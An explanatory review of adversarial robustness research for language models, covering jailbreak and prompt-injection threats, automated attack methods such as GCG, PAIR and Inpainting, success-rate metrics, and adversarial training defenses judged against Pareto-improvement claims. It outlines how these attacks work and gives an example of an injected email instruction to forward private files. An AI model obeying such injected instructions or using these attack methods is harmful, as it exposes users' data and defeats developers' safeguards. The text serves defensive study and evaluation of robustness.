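# Claims that one robustness method is a Pareto improvement over others: how they are tested against automated attacks and what the evidence shows

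## Attacks, defenses and the meaning of a Pareto improvement

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behavior when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, researchers focus mostly on two failures. The model may help with something its developer trained it to refuse, or it may obey instructions that a stranger has planted in a text it is reading. Researchers have proposed many ways to train models against these failures, but nearly all have drawbacks. The trained model may refuse harmless questions or answer ordinary ones slightly worse. Papers on new methods therefore usually report both robustness and usefulness, and researchers often claim a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that the new method is better on at least one measure and worse on none.

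In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. In robustness research, it means that a method does better on at least one measurement and worse on none. The claim therefore depends on which measurements researchers choose. If they leave out the one attack that breaks a method, or the one test on which it got worse, they can report a trade-off as a Pareto improvement.

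### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and access

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two main threats by whose intent the attacker works against. In a *jailbreak*, the user works against the developer, usually to get harmful content from the model, while in a *prompt injection*, an outsider works against the user. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's email may open a message containing an instruction to forward private files, and follow it as if the user had asked. The harm then falls on the user, through leaked data, deleted files or unintended emails.

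A *threat model* states what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. Access matters most for reading a results table. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word) or only the finished text. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also allows for *transfer attacks*, in which an attacker with no access to the target model prepares prompts on another model and hopes they work on the target too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while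 customers of a commercial chatbot normally see only text.

### The main families of automated attack

An automated attack is a program that searches for inputs that make a model fail, without a person writing each one. About eight of these attacks appear often in papers on defenses.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a short string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This requires white-box access and a lot of compute. Nasr and colleagues note that a standard run takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each, so optimizing a 20-token suffix takes 256,000 queries.

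PAIR uses a second language model, which writes a prompt, reads the target's reply, then revises the prompt and tries again. It needs only text access to the target, and the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a successful attack typically takes fewer than twenty queries. TAP works similarly but explores several lines of revision at once, as branches of a tree. PAP also uses a language model to rewrite the request, but each rewrite follows one of a list of persuasion strategies and uses no feedback from the target. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreak prompts and applies a genetic algorithm, which makes variants, keeps the ones that do best and combines them.

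Best-of-N, the crudest of these attacks, makes random changes to the surface of a request and submits new versions until one works. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call it purely random and "model-unspecific", yet elsewhere they class its prompts, together with GCG's, as model-specific. Both descriptions can be right, because the changes aren't tailored to any model, but the versions that work on one model tend not to work on another.

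Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in a noisy or blank sequence over several passes, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. A diffusion model can therefore fill in the beginning of a text given its end. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) fix a response and sample prompts that would plausibly come before it, without access to the target model. According to them, this works because language models train on overlapping text and so learn largely similar associations between prompts and replies.

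In the last family of attacks, a white-box attacker directly changes the *embedding* of each token, which is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it. Most of the resulting inputs correspond to no string that anyone could type. These attacks are an unrealistic threat to a deployed chatbot, but the search is fast, so they are now commonly used in training.

A single table may mix attacks that study the target with attacks that ignore it. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR search afresh against every defended model, whereas PAP and a set of fixed human-written templates run without looking at it. (An *adaptive* attack goes further than either, since its designer builds or tunes it with knowledge of the particular defense.)

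### Behaviors, success rates and the worst case

To compare defenses, researchers need a common list of *behaviors*, the harmful requests that an attack tries to get the model to fulfill. HarmBench has 510 behaviors, 400 with text only and 110 with an image. The text behaviors are 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that refer to a supplied passage of context. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 of the 510 for development and forbid tuning an attack or defense on the other 410.

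*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) offers a shorter list of 100 misuse behaviors in ten categories, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests help identify models that refuse whenever a topic sounds bad. The list overlaps with HarmBench, since 27% of its behaviors come from HarmBench and the competition dataset that preceded it. A method trained on one list and tested on the other, as in Hu and colleagues' work, may therefore be tested on some requests used in its training. Newer benchmarks exist, such as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which uses paired evaluations and a measure called the Resilience Gap, but papers from 2026 still use the older two.

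Chao and colleagues state the attacker's task compactly:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}.$$

Here $P$ is a prompt, $\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of token sequences of any length, $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the model's reply, and $G$ is the harmful goal. The *judge* is the person, rule or other model that decides whether the reply counts as a success. The definition does not require $P$ to be readable or to resemble the original request.

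The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of behaviors for which the judge counted the attack as successful. HarmBench builds it up from single prompts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big).$$

For a behavior $y$, the attack $g$ produces test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The model $f$ answers each with up to $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. Averaging these scores over behaviors gives the number in the table. With one prompt per behavior, this is the share of behaviors for which the attack succeeds.

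When an attack samples many prompts per behavior, the share of prompts that succeed can differ greatly from the share of behaviors broken. Lüdke and colleagues count a behavior as broken if any of $N$ sampled prompts works. If each sample has an independent chance $\alpha$ of success, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-\alpha)^N$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $N = 100$, the attack succeeds on 5% of prompts and on over 99% of behaviors, and an author could call either figure the attack success rate (ASR).

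One ASR describes one attack on one model, and the numbers vary enormously. Against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024 that is still a favorite test subject, Lüdke and colleagues measured success rates from 13% for one gradient-based attack to 100% for Best-of-N and for Inpainting. HarmBench's comparison of 18 attacks on 33 models had already shown that no attack broke every model and that no model withstood every attack. A real attacker can of course try several. Hence the *worst-case ASR*, the share of behaviors broken by at least one attack in the set:

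$$\text{worst-case ASR} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\;\max_{a\in A}\; s(a,b),$$

where $B$ is the set of behaviors, $A$ the set of attacks, and $s(a,b)$ is 1 if attack $a$ broke behavior $b$ and 0 otherwise. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, call this ALO-ASR, for "at least one", and Hu and colleagues call it Best-of-All. It can be noticeably higher than the best single attack, because different attacks break different behaviors. On 40 HarmBench behaviors, Dékány and colleagues found that the most successful attack on undefended Llama 3 8B broke 33, while their seven attacks together (counting plain requests as one) broke 36.

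A worst-case attack success rate (ASR) covers only the attacks that someone ran, so adding an attack can raise it but never lower it. Dékány and colleagues report a worst-case ASR of 15% on Llama 3 8B for the version of their MixAT training that includes GCG examples. Hu and colleagues later tested this version with Inpainting among the attacks and got 77%. Inpainting accounts for nearly all of that figure, since none of their other attacks exceeded 4%. They also used different behaviors and a different judge, but those differences probably don't explain the increase.

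### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard recipe for robustness is *adversarial training*: attack the model during training and teach it to withstand what the attack finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later papers start from:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

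In this formula, $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages this maximum loss over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make the average small. In practice, a computer alternates between attacking a batch of examples and updating the parameters on the attacked versions.

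Language models need a different loss, because there is no single correct label. In the form that Dékány and colleagues give, which goes back to HarmBench, training minimizes the average of

$$\log P_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x)\; -\; \log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x)\; -\; \log P_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the attacked prompt, $\hat y$ is a harmful reply, $y_s$ is a safe refusal, $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary exchange, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a reply. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply, and the second pushes it toward refusing. The third is meant to protect *utility*, which combines the model's capability and its willingness to answer ordinary users. More weight on the third term keeps the model helpful but makes it easier to attack successfully, while less weight tends to increase *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless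 requests. Each setting yields one *operating point*, a particular balance of robustness and utility.

If the inner maximum is small everywhere, no allowed change can fool the model, and Mądry and colleagues rightly treat this as a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only $\mathcal{S}$, and it assumes that the search found the true maximum. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of changes too small to notice, but a person attempting a jailbreak can type anything, so any $\mathcal{S}$ a language-model trainer picks (paraphrases, suffixes, small shifts of the embeddings) is narrower than the real threat. Hu and colleagues add that training averages over a finite list of harmful prompts rather than everything people might write, and they blame this for adversarially trained models still failing against simple rewording and translation.

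### What it means to dominate

One method *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In symbols, with $z_m(a)$ for the score of method $a$ on measure $m$ and every measure arranged so that higher is better, $a$ dominates $b$ when

$$z_m(a) \ge z_m(b)\ \text{ for all } m, \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{m^*}(a) > z_{m^*}(b)\ \text{ for some } m^*.$$

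Suppose three hypothetical methods and the model they start from have the scores below. Robustness is 100 minus the worst-case ASR, and utility is the percentage of harmless tasks done properly.

| | Robustness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 10 | 95 |
| Method A | 80 | 70 |
| Method B | 60 | 90 |
| Method C | 55 | 85 |

B dominates C because it is both harder to break and more useful, so there is no reason to choose C when B is available. A and B are *incomparable* because A is harder to break but B is more useful, and the better choice depends on what the model is for. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of results that no other available result dominates. Here it consists of A, B and the undefended model.

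A method can be on the Pareto frontier and still be of little use. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on robustness and 0 on utility, and no method with robustness below 100 can dominate it. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), which uses dominance to choose among candidate corrections to an AI agent's mistakes, sets minimum scores first, so that candidates which only refuse are removed before the frontier is computed. Results tables for defenses rarely set such minimums. In *ASGuard* (2025), a defense called circuit breakers reaches an ASR of 0%, but over-refusal lowers its score on the other axis to 30.6. No method with a higher ASR can dominate that result, however much more useful it is.

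Researchers use "Pareto improvement" and similar terms for three different achievements, which the invented table helps to distinguish. *Dominating a rival* is what B does to C. A method can do this and still be worse than other methods: a new one with 57 on robustness and 87 on utility would also dominate C, but would be a poor choice next to B. *Extending the frontier* means adding a result that nothing available dominates. If A were the new method, it would extend the frontier without dominating anything. *Dominating the undefended model* means gaining robustness without doing worse on any measure. None of the three methods does this, since all score below the undefended model's 95 on utility. A phrase like "without losing capability" implies this third achievement.

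Two of these can appear in the same paper. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aim to expand the frontier, then report that their method "usually Pareto dominates" two rivals. They trained each method several times at different attack strengths and plotted all the results, which is better evidence than comparing one operating point per method. The claim still covers only two rivals, and "usually" allows for exceptions.

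Hu and colleagues also vary the weight on utility and the number of attack steps, and find that their method "consistently expands the Pareto-front". Their plot shows robustness to Inpainting against compliance with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. The method trains on prompts generated by Inpainting, so it should perform best against that attack. The main results table, which covers five attacks, also includes undefended Llama 3 8B. Training cuts that model's worst-case ASR from 100% to 36% and leaves its general knowledge unchanged, but lowers its compliance on XSTest from 66% to 46%. The method may well extend the frontier, but at this operating point it does not dominate the undefended model.

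*TERM* (2026) makes a bolder claim. It plots average defense success against over-refusal for an undefended model, seven defenses and its own method, and reports that its method has the highest defense success and the lowest over-refusal on all three models tested. On these two measures alone, that would make it a Pareto improvement over all seven defenses and the undefended model. But defense success is averaged over attacks, and a method can have the best average and still do worse than another defense against the attack that a determined person would choose.

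## How the main robustness training methods work

Methods for adversarially training language models differ mainly in what the training attack is allowed to change. An attack that edits text produces prompts a real user could type, but searching through combinations of tokens is slow. An attack that edits numbers inside the model, such as embeddings, is much faster but less realistic. Most methods since 2024 are designed to protect against typed attacks while using nearly as little compute as training on numerical ones.

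The jailbreak experiments for these methods use open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The results are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence about how hard today's leading systems are to jailbreak.

### R2D2: training on GCG suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues published Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) with HarmBench in 2024. R2D2 trains a model on the suffixes that GCG finds. Training needs new attack prompts at every step because the model keeps changing, but GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 data-center GPU.

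R2D2 avoids this by reusing its attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, it draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and updates the model on the results. The improved prompts return to the pool, so the next attack on them starts where the last one stopped. Every 50 training steps, it resets 20% of the pool, which keeps the suffixes varied.

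The update lowers the sum of three losses, an early form of the three-part loss given above:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1-P_\theta(\hat y\mid \hat x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log P_\theta(y_s\mid \hat x),\qquad L_{\text{utility}} = -\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

Here $\hat x$ is a harmful request with its suffix, and $\hat y$ is the agreeing reply that GCG is designed to make likely, so the away loss directly opposes GCG. The toward loss always uses the same refusal, $y_s$, and the utility loss uses exchanges $(x_u, y_u)$ from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations.

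Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2 for 500 steps, which took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of behaviors, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The R2D2 model also had a lower attack success rate on every attack than Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without R2D2. But the gain was smaller against attacks very different from GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and the researchers concluded that training might need several different attacks. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, the model got 6.0 and the standard chat version of Mistral 7B got 6.5. The researchers describe this as preserving general performance, but the modest loss means that R2D2 was not a Pareto improvement over the standard model.

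### Latent adversarial training: perturbing hidden states

Casper and colleagues moved the attack inside the model. A neural network processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden or *latent* state. Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the network into early layers $f_\theta$ and later layers $g_\theta$, and lets the attacker change what passes between them:

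$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This is the usual min-max problem with the perturbation $\delta_i$ in a different place. The radius $r$ limits the size of the perturbation. The attack is *untargeted*, meaning it raises the loss on the correct output $y_i$ without aiming for any particular wrong one.

Casper and colleagues suggest that training a model against perturbed hidden states could fix problems that the developer has not yet found, even though nobody expects a real attacker to edit those states in a deployed model. They reason that a network gradually turns its input into more compact and abstract representations, so some failures may be hard to trigger by searching over inputs but easy to trigger from a hidden state. However, many of the perturbed states are ones that no input could produce, so the training may address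 failures that cannot happen.

Their claim that LAT usually Pareto-dominates its rivals applies to LAT in the best layer, and the support varies widely by task. For image classification, LAT produced every point on the measured frontiers, and its gain in area under the frontier was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training on attacks that neither method had trained on. For a text classifier, the gain was 1.1% greater, and LAT led only in the middle of the frontier, where robustness and ordinary performance are most balanced.

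The researchers used Llama 2 7B Chat to test whether training removes *trojans*, hidden triggers planted in the training data. LAT dominated on one dataset and ordinary adversarial training dominated on another, although the trojans were the same in both. They did not test jailbreaks. In the text experiments, "ordinary" adversarial training meant perturbing token embeddings, so they did not compare LAT with training on attacks written as text, such as R2D2's.

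Casper and colleagues chose the "best layer" for LAT by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. The competing method had no equivalent setting to tune. They report that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and takes more effort to configure. Someone who picked a layer without such a sweep could get a worse result than the reported frontier.

### CAT: perturbing token embeddings

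Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, attacks the token embeddings. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), asked whether a model that resists such attacks would also resist attacks made of real text. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$, the program repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big),$$

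where $x+\delta$ means the embeddings of $x$ shifted by $\delta$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each repetition moves every number a little in whichever direction makes the harmful reply more likely. CAT takes ten such steps, and keeps the shift of each token within 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding.

CAT's losses follow R2D2's, with one change. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's away loss gave a considerably worse balance of robustness and utility, so they minimize $\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$ directly. The two versions differ most when the harmful reply is already unlikely. If its probability is $p$, the slope of R2D2's loss, $-\log(1-p)$, with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ falls. The slope of $\log p$ is always 1, so training keeps pushing the probability down however unlikely the reply becomes. To limit this, CAT adds cut-offs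 that almost flatten the away and toward losses past a threshold.

The same paper introduces CAPO, which needs no utility data. It adapts a method for training on preferences between two answers, and minimizes

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{P_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

$\theta_0$ is the original model, so $h$ measures how much training has shifted the balance from the harmful reply toward the refusal. The loss is lowest when $h$ reaches $1/(2\beta)$, which discourages further drift from the original model. A smaller $\beta$ raises this target, and in the experiments it gave more robustness and less utility, so changing $\beta$ changes the trade-off between the two.

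#### The 299-fold saving

Xhonneux and colleagues claim a better trade-off than R2D2 with "over 299 times" less compute. They measure compute by counting forward passes, in which the model processes an input, and backward passes, in which the computer works out gradients. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to make one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 10 of each, so R2D2 uses 128.5 times as many. For complete training runs, they list about 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. R2D2's total is therefore about 299 times CAPO's and about 708 times CAT's.

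Both ratios depend on the size of R2D2's run. Xhonneux and colleagues assume 2,000 steps with a batch size of 256, whereas the HarmBench paper describes 500 steps that update eight attack prompts each. At 2,570 passes per prompt, the attacks in that smaller run would take about 10.3 million passes, which is about 19 times as many as CAPO needs and 44 times as many as CAT. The saving in compute is still large, and it made adversarial training possible for groups without much hardware.

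#### Does robustness to embeddings carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that training against embedding attacks also makes models more robust to typed attacks. They trained Gemma, a small model, with CAPO but without the embedding attacks and found no gain in robustness, so the attacks must matter. They also compared trained Gemma models and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, a typed attack. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation rests on only four models, all trained from the same base model, and the comparison covers no other typed attack.

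CAT did better than R2D2 on some measures and worse on others, so it was not a Pareto improvement. On 40 harmless requests worded like HarmBench's harmful ones, the CAT version of Zephyr 7B answered 97.5% and the R2D2 version 42.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, CAT scored 56.7 and R2D2 61.7. Against PAIR, the chart shows attack success rates of 0% for CAT and 60% for R2D2, although the text gives 10% and 40%. Dékány and colleagues later tested the released models and found that PAIR succeeded more often against CAT (42.5%) than against R2D2 (7.5%).

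### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the latent attacker a specific goal. Instead of pushing the model away from a good answer in any direction, the attacker looks for a hidden-state change that makes the model give a harmful reply. It minimizes

$$-\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\theta(y_s\mid x,\delta)\big),$$

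which makes the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely. The model then trains on the same two terms with $\hat y$ and $y_s$ swapped. A further term protects ordinary behavior, either through training on harmless conversations or through a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. The KL penalty generally worked better.

In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate size limit for each. It changes only the hidden states at the prompt's tokens.

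Sheshadri and colleagues report that on Llama 2 7B Chat their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes. Their method used 9 times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as many. The difference in GPU hours is smaller, at about 36 times. The model they tested also combines latent attacks with CAT's embedding attacks, so the results are not due only to LAT. Training with the embedding attacks alone took the same number of passes as the combined method and had already lowered PAIR's success rate to 3.0%, below R2D2's 6.5%.

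On Llama 3 8B, the method is better described as a trade-off. Compared with ordinary refusal training, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. But the MMLU score fell from 63.9 to 61.3, and refusal training also did better, by smaller margins, on the two other measures of ordinary performance.

The researchers also ran an untargeted version on Llama 3. It hurt general performance less and gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks, but it was much weaker against GCG and *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. This makes sense because both attacks are designed to start the model on an agreeing answer, and the targeted version trains the model to resist this.

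Other defenses also work on hidden states. According to Hu and colleagues, circuit breakers remap the representations behind harmful replies, and Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT) trains the model under an attack that removes internal features the model uses to refuse.

### MixAT: perturbing embeddings around paraphrases

By 2025, researchers could train cheaply against small shifts around a plain harmful request. A paraphrase can lie far outside that neighborhood. Mixed adversarial training, or *MixAT*, therefore begins with a paraphrase and searches around it. Its perturbation set is

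$$\mathcal N_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\big\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal P(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le r\,\big\},$$

where $\mathcal P(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of request $x$ that PAP can write and $\delta$ is an embedding shift of the kind used in CAT. For each batch, the program chooses between paraphrases and plain requests with equal probability, and attacks the embeddings in either case. The paraphrases draw at random on all 40 of PAP's persuasion strategies. The losses are the familiar away, toward and utility terms.

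Dékány and colleagues compared this with simpler versions, including DualAT, which alternates between paraphrases and embedding attacks without combining them. The table gives the worst-case attack success rate over seven attacks, in percent.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Embedding attacks only (CAT) | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 70.0 |
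| Alternating between the two (DualAT) | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Embedding attacks around paraphrases (MixAT) | 15.0 | 25.0 |

Using both kinds of attack clearly helps a lot, but the evidence for combining them in a single example is weaker. MixAT beats DualAT by three of the 40 test behaviors on Zephyr (7.5 points) and five on Llama (12.5 points). Generating the attacks during training mattered more than combining them in one example. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance on the untrained model, the worst-case rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

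Dékány and colleagues report a worst-case attack success rate (ASR) under 20% for MixAT, against over 50% for earlier defenses. This fits their results on Zephyr 7B and two Qwen models, where MixAT scored between 7.5% and 15%. It does not quite fit Llama 3 8B, where plain MixAT scored 25% and the released targeted LAT model scored 40%. Neither dominated the other there, because MixAT was harder to break but LAT complied with more of the harmless requests in XSTest (63.6%, against 40% for MixAT). They could not reproduce the released LAT model's robustness with the public code, and the LAT model they trained themselves had an ASR of 67.5%.

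A variant that takes more compute replaces some of the examples with GCG suffixes, again with embedding attacks added. The GCG examples make up 10% of the training mix, and GCG runs for 100 steps on each instead of the 500 used in testing. The variant reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 22.5% to 2.5%.

#### What the methods cost to train

Dékány and colleagues estimated the cost of training Zephyr 7B with each method. They took R2D2's training time from the HarmBench paper. The H200 is a newer and faster GPU than the A100.

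| Method | GPUs | Time | Steps | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | 2,000 | $192.00 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 760 | $20.00 |
| Targeted LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 100 | $8.30 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | 300 | $11.20 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 300 | $80.20 |

CAT costs about a tenth as much as R2D2 in dollars, a much smaller gap than the 299-fold figure suggests. This is probably partly because a count of attack passes leaves out the rest of training, such as training on harmless conversations. GPUs can also evaluate GCG's many candidate suffixes in large batches, so each forward pass costs relatively little.

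MixAT costs less than CAT in this table only because it runs for fewer steps. Each MixAT step took longer, at about 48 seconds compared with about 32 for CAT on the same two A100s. All of these costs are small, even R2D2's, but they grow roughly in proportion to model size, and a developer comparing several operating points has to pay for each run.

There is a cheaper way to get several operating points. MixAT and CAT usually train *LoRA adapters*, small add-on matrices, and leave the original weights $W_0$ alone. After training, one can multiply the adapter by a number $\lambda$:

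$$W = W_0+\lambda AB.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the trained one. On Zephyr 7B, Dékány and colleagues found that values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of utility, while values above 1 caused much over-refusal. As $\lambda$ rose, attack success rates fell faster for MixAT than for CAT, and MixAT's utility was similar or better throughout.

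### DAT: sampling the prompts themselves

Distributional adversarial training, or DAT, published in February 2026, is the answer that Hu and colleagues give to the problem of training on a finite list of prompts. They express the problem with two quantities. The *population robust risk* is the average worst-case loss over the true distribution $q$ of prompts and replies:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

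The *empirical robust risk* is the same average over a finite training set. Training can directly lower only this empirical risk, which leaves two sources of error. One is data coverage, meaning how much of natural language the training set represents. The other is local optimization, since the search for $\delta$ may not find the worst change around a given prompt. CAT addresses local optimization, while its data coverage depends on its list of prompts.

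To improve coverage, DAT fixes a harmful reply and samples prompts for it from a diffusion model, as the Inpainting attack does. Then it runs CAT on them. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{\hat y\sim \mathcal D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid \hat y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \log\frac{P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{P_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)}\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_{\text{ret}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

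$\mathcal D_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful replies, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, and the fraction combines the away and toward losses. The last term is a KL penalty on ordinary prompts $\mathcal D_{\text{ret}}$, weighted by $\lambda$.

Hu and colleagues sample 1,000 prompts for each of 100 HarmBench training behaviors. They run each prompt on the model they want to defend, score the reply for harmfulness, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per behavior. Training on these 1,600 prompts uses 20 embedding-attack steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The radius is so large that in practice only the number of steps limits the attack, so "local" describes the search only loosely.

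DAT's reported worst-case ASR on Llama 3 8B is 36%, less than half that of any earlier method tested. Testing parts of the method separately supports the split into two errors. When the model was trained on the sampled prompts without embedding attacks, Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time and Inpainting 23%. With CAT alone, the rates were 0% for Best-of-N and 88% for Inpainting. DAT resisted both attacks, with rates of 0% and 32%, though it was a little weaker against Inpainting than training on the sampled prompts alone.

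#### The 2Mε bound

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far DAT's training target can be from the population risk. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the robust risk when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

on two assumptions. The robust loss must always lie between $-M$ and $M$, and the diffusion model must be close to the true distribution of prompts:

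$$\mathbb E_{y}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The proof starts with one harmful reply, for which the two risks are averages of the same loss over different distributions of prompts. If a function stays between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times their total variation distance. Averaging over all harmful replies gives the result.

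The theorem is correct, but it offers less reassurance than it may seem to. Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$. The value of $\varepsilon$ could easily be large, because small differences in the probability of each token add up over a long prompt. A logarithmic loss also has no upper limit unless it is clipped. The researchers note this, but they removed CAT's cut-offs from their training because doing so improved robustness.

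The theorem also doesn't fully match the training procedure. Its bound covers every prompt the diffusion model might sample, but training uses only the 16 most effective of each 1,000. With compliance on harmless requests held equal, training on the best 16 prompts gave 78% robustness to Inpainting, compared with 39% for the worst 16 and 46% for a single good prompt per behavior. The theorem explains why a wider sample of natural prompts should help, but DAT's success seems to depend at least as much on selecting the most effective ones.

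Population risk is also an incomplete measure, because it weights prompts by how often they occur in natural language, whereas an attacker can search for a rare prompt that works. Hu and colleagues accept this deliberately because their training budget is limited and they would rather cover the likely prompts. They rely on the embedding attacks to protect against unusual ones.

### Refinements of CAT since April 2026

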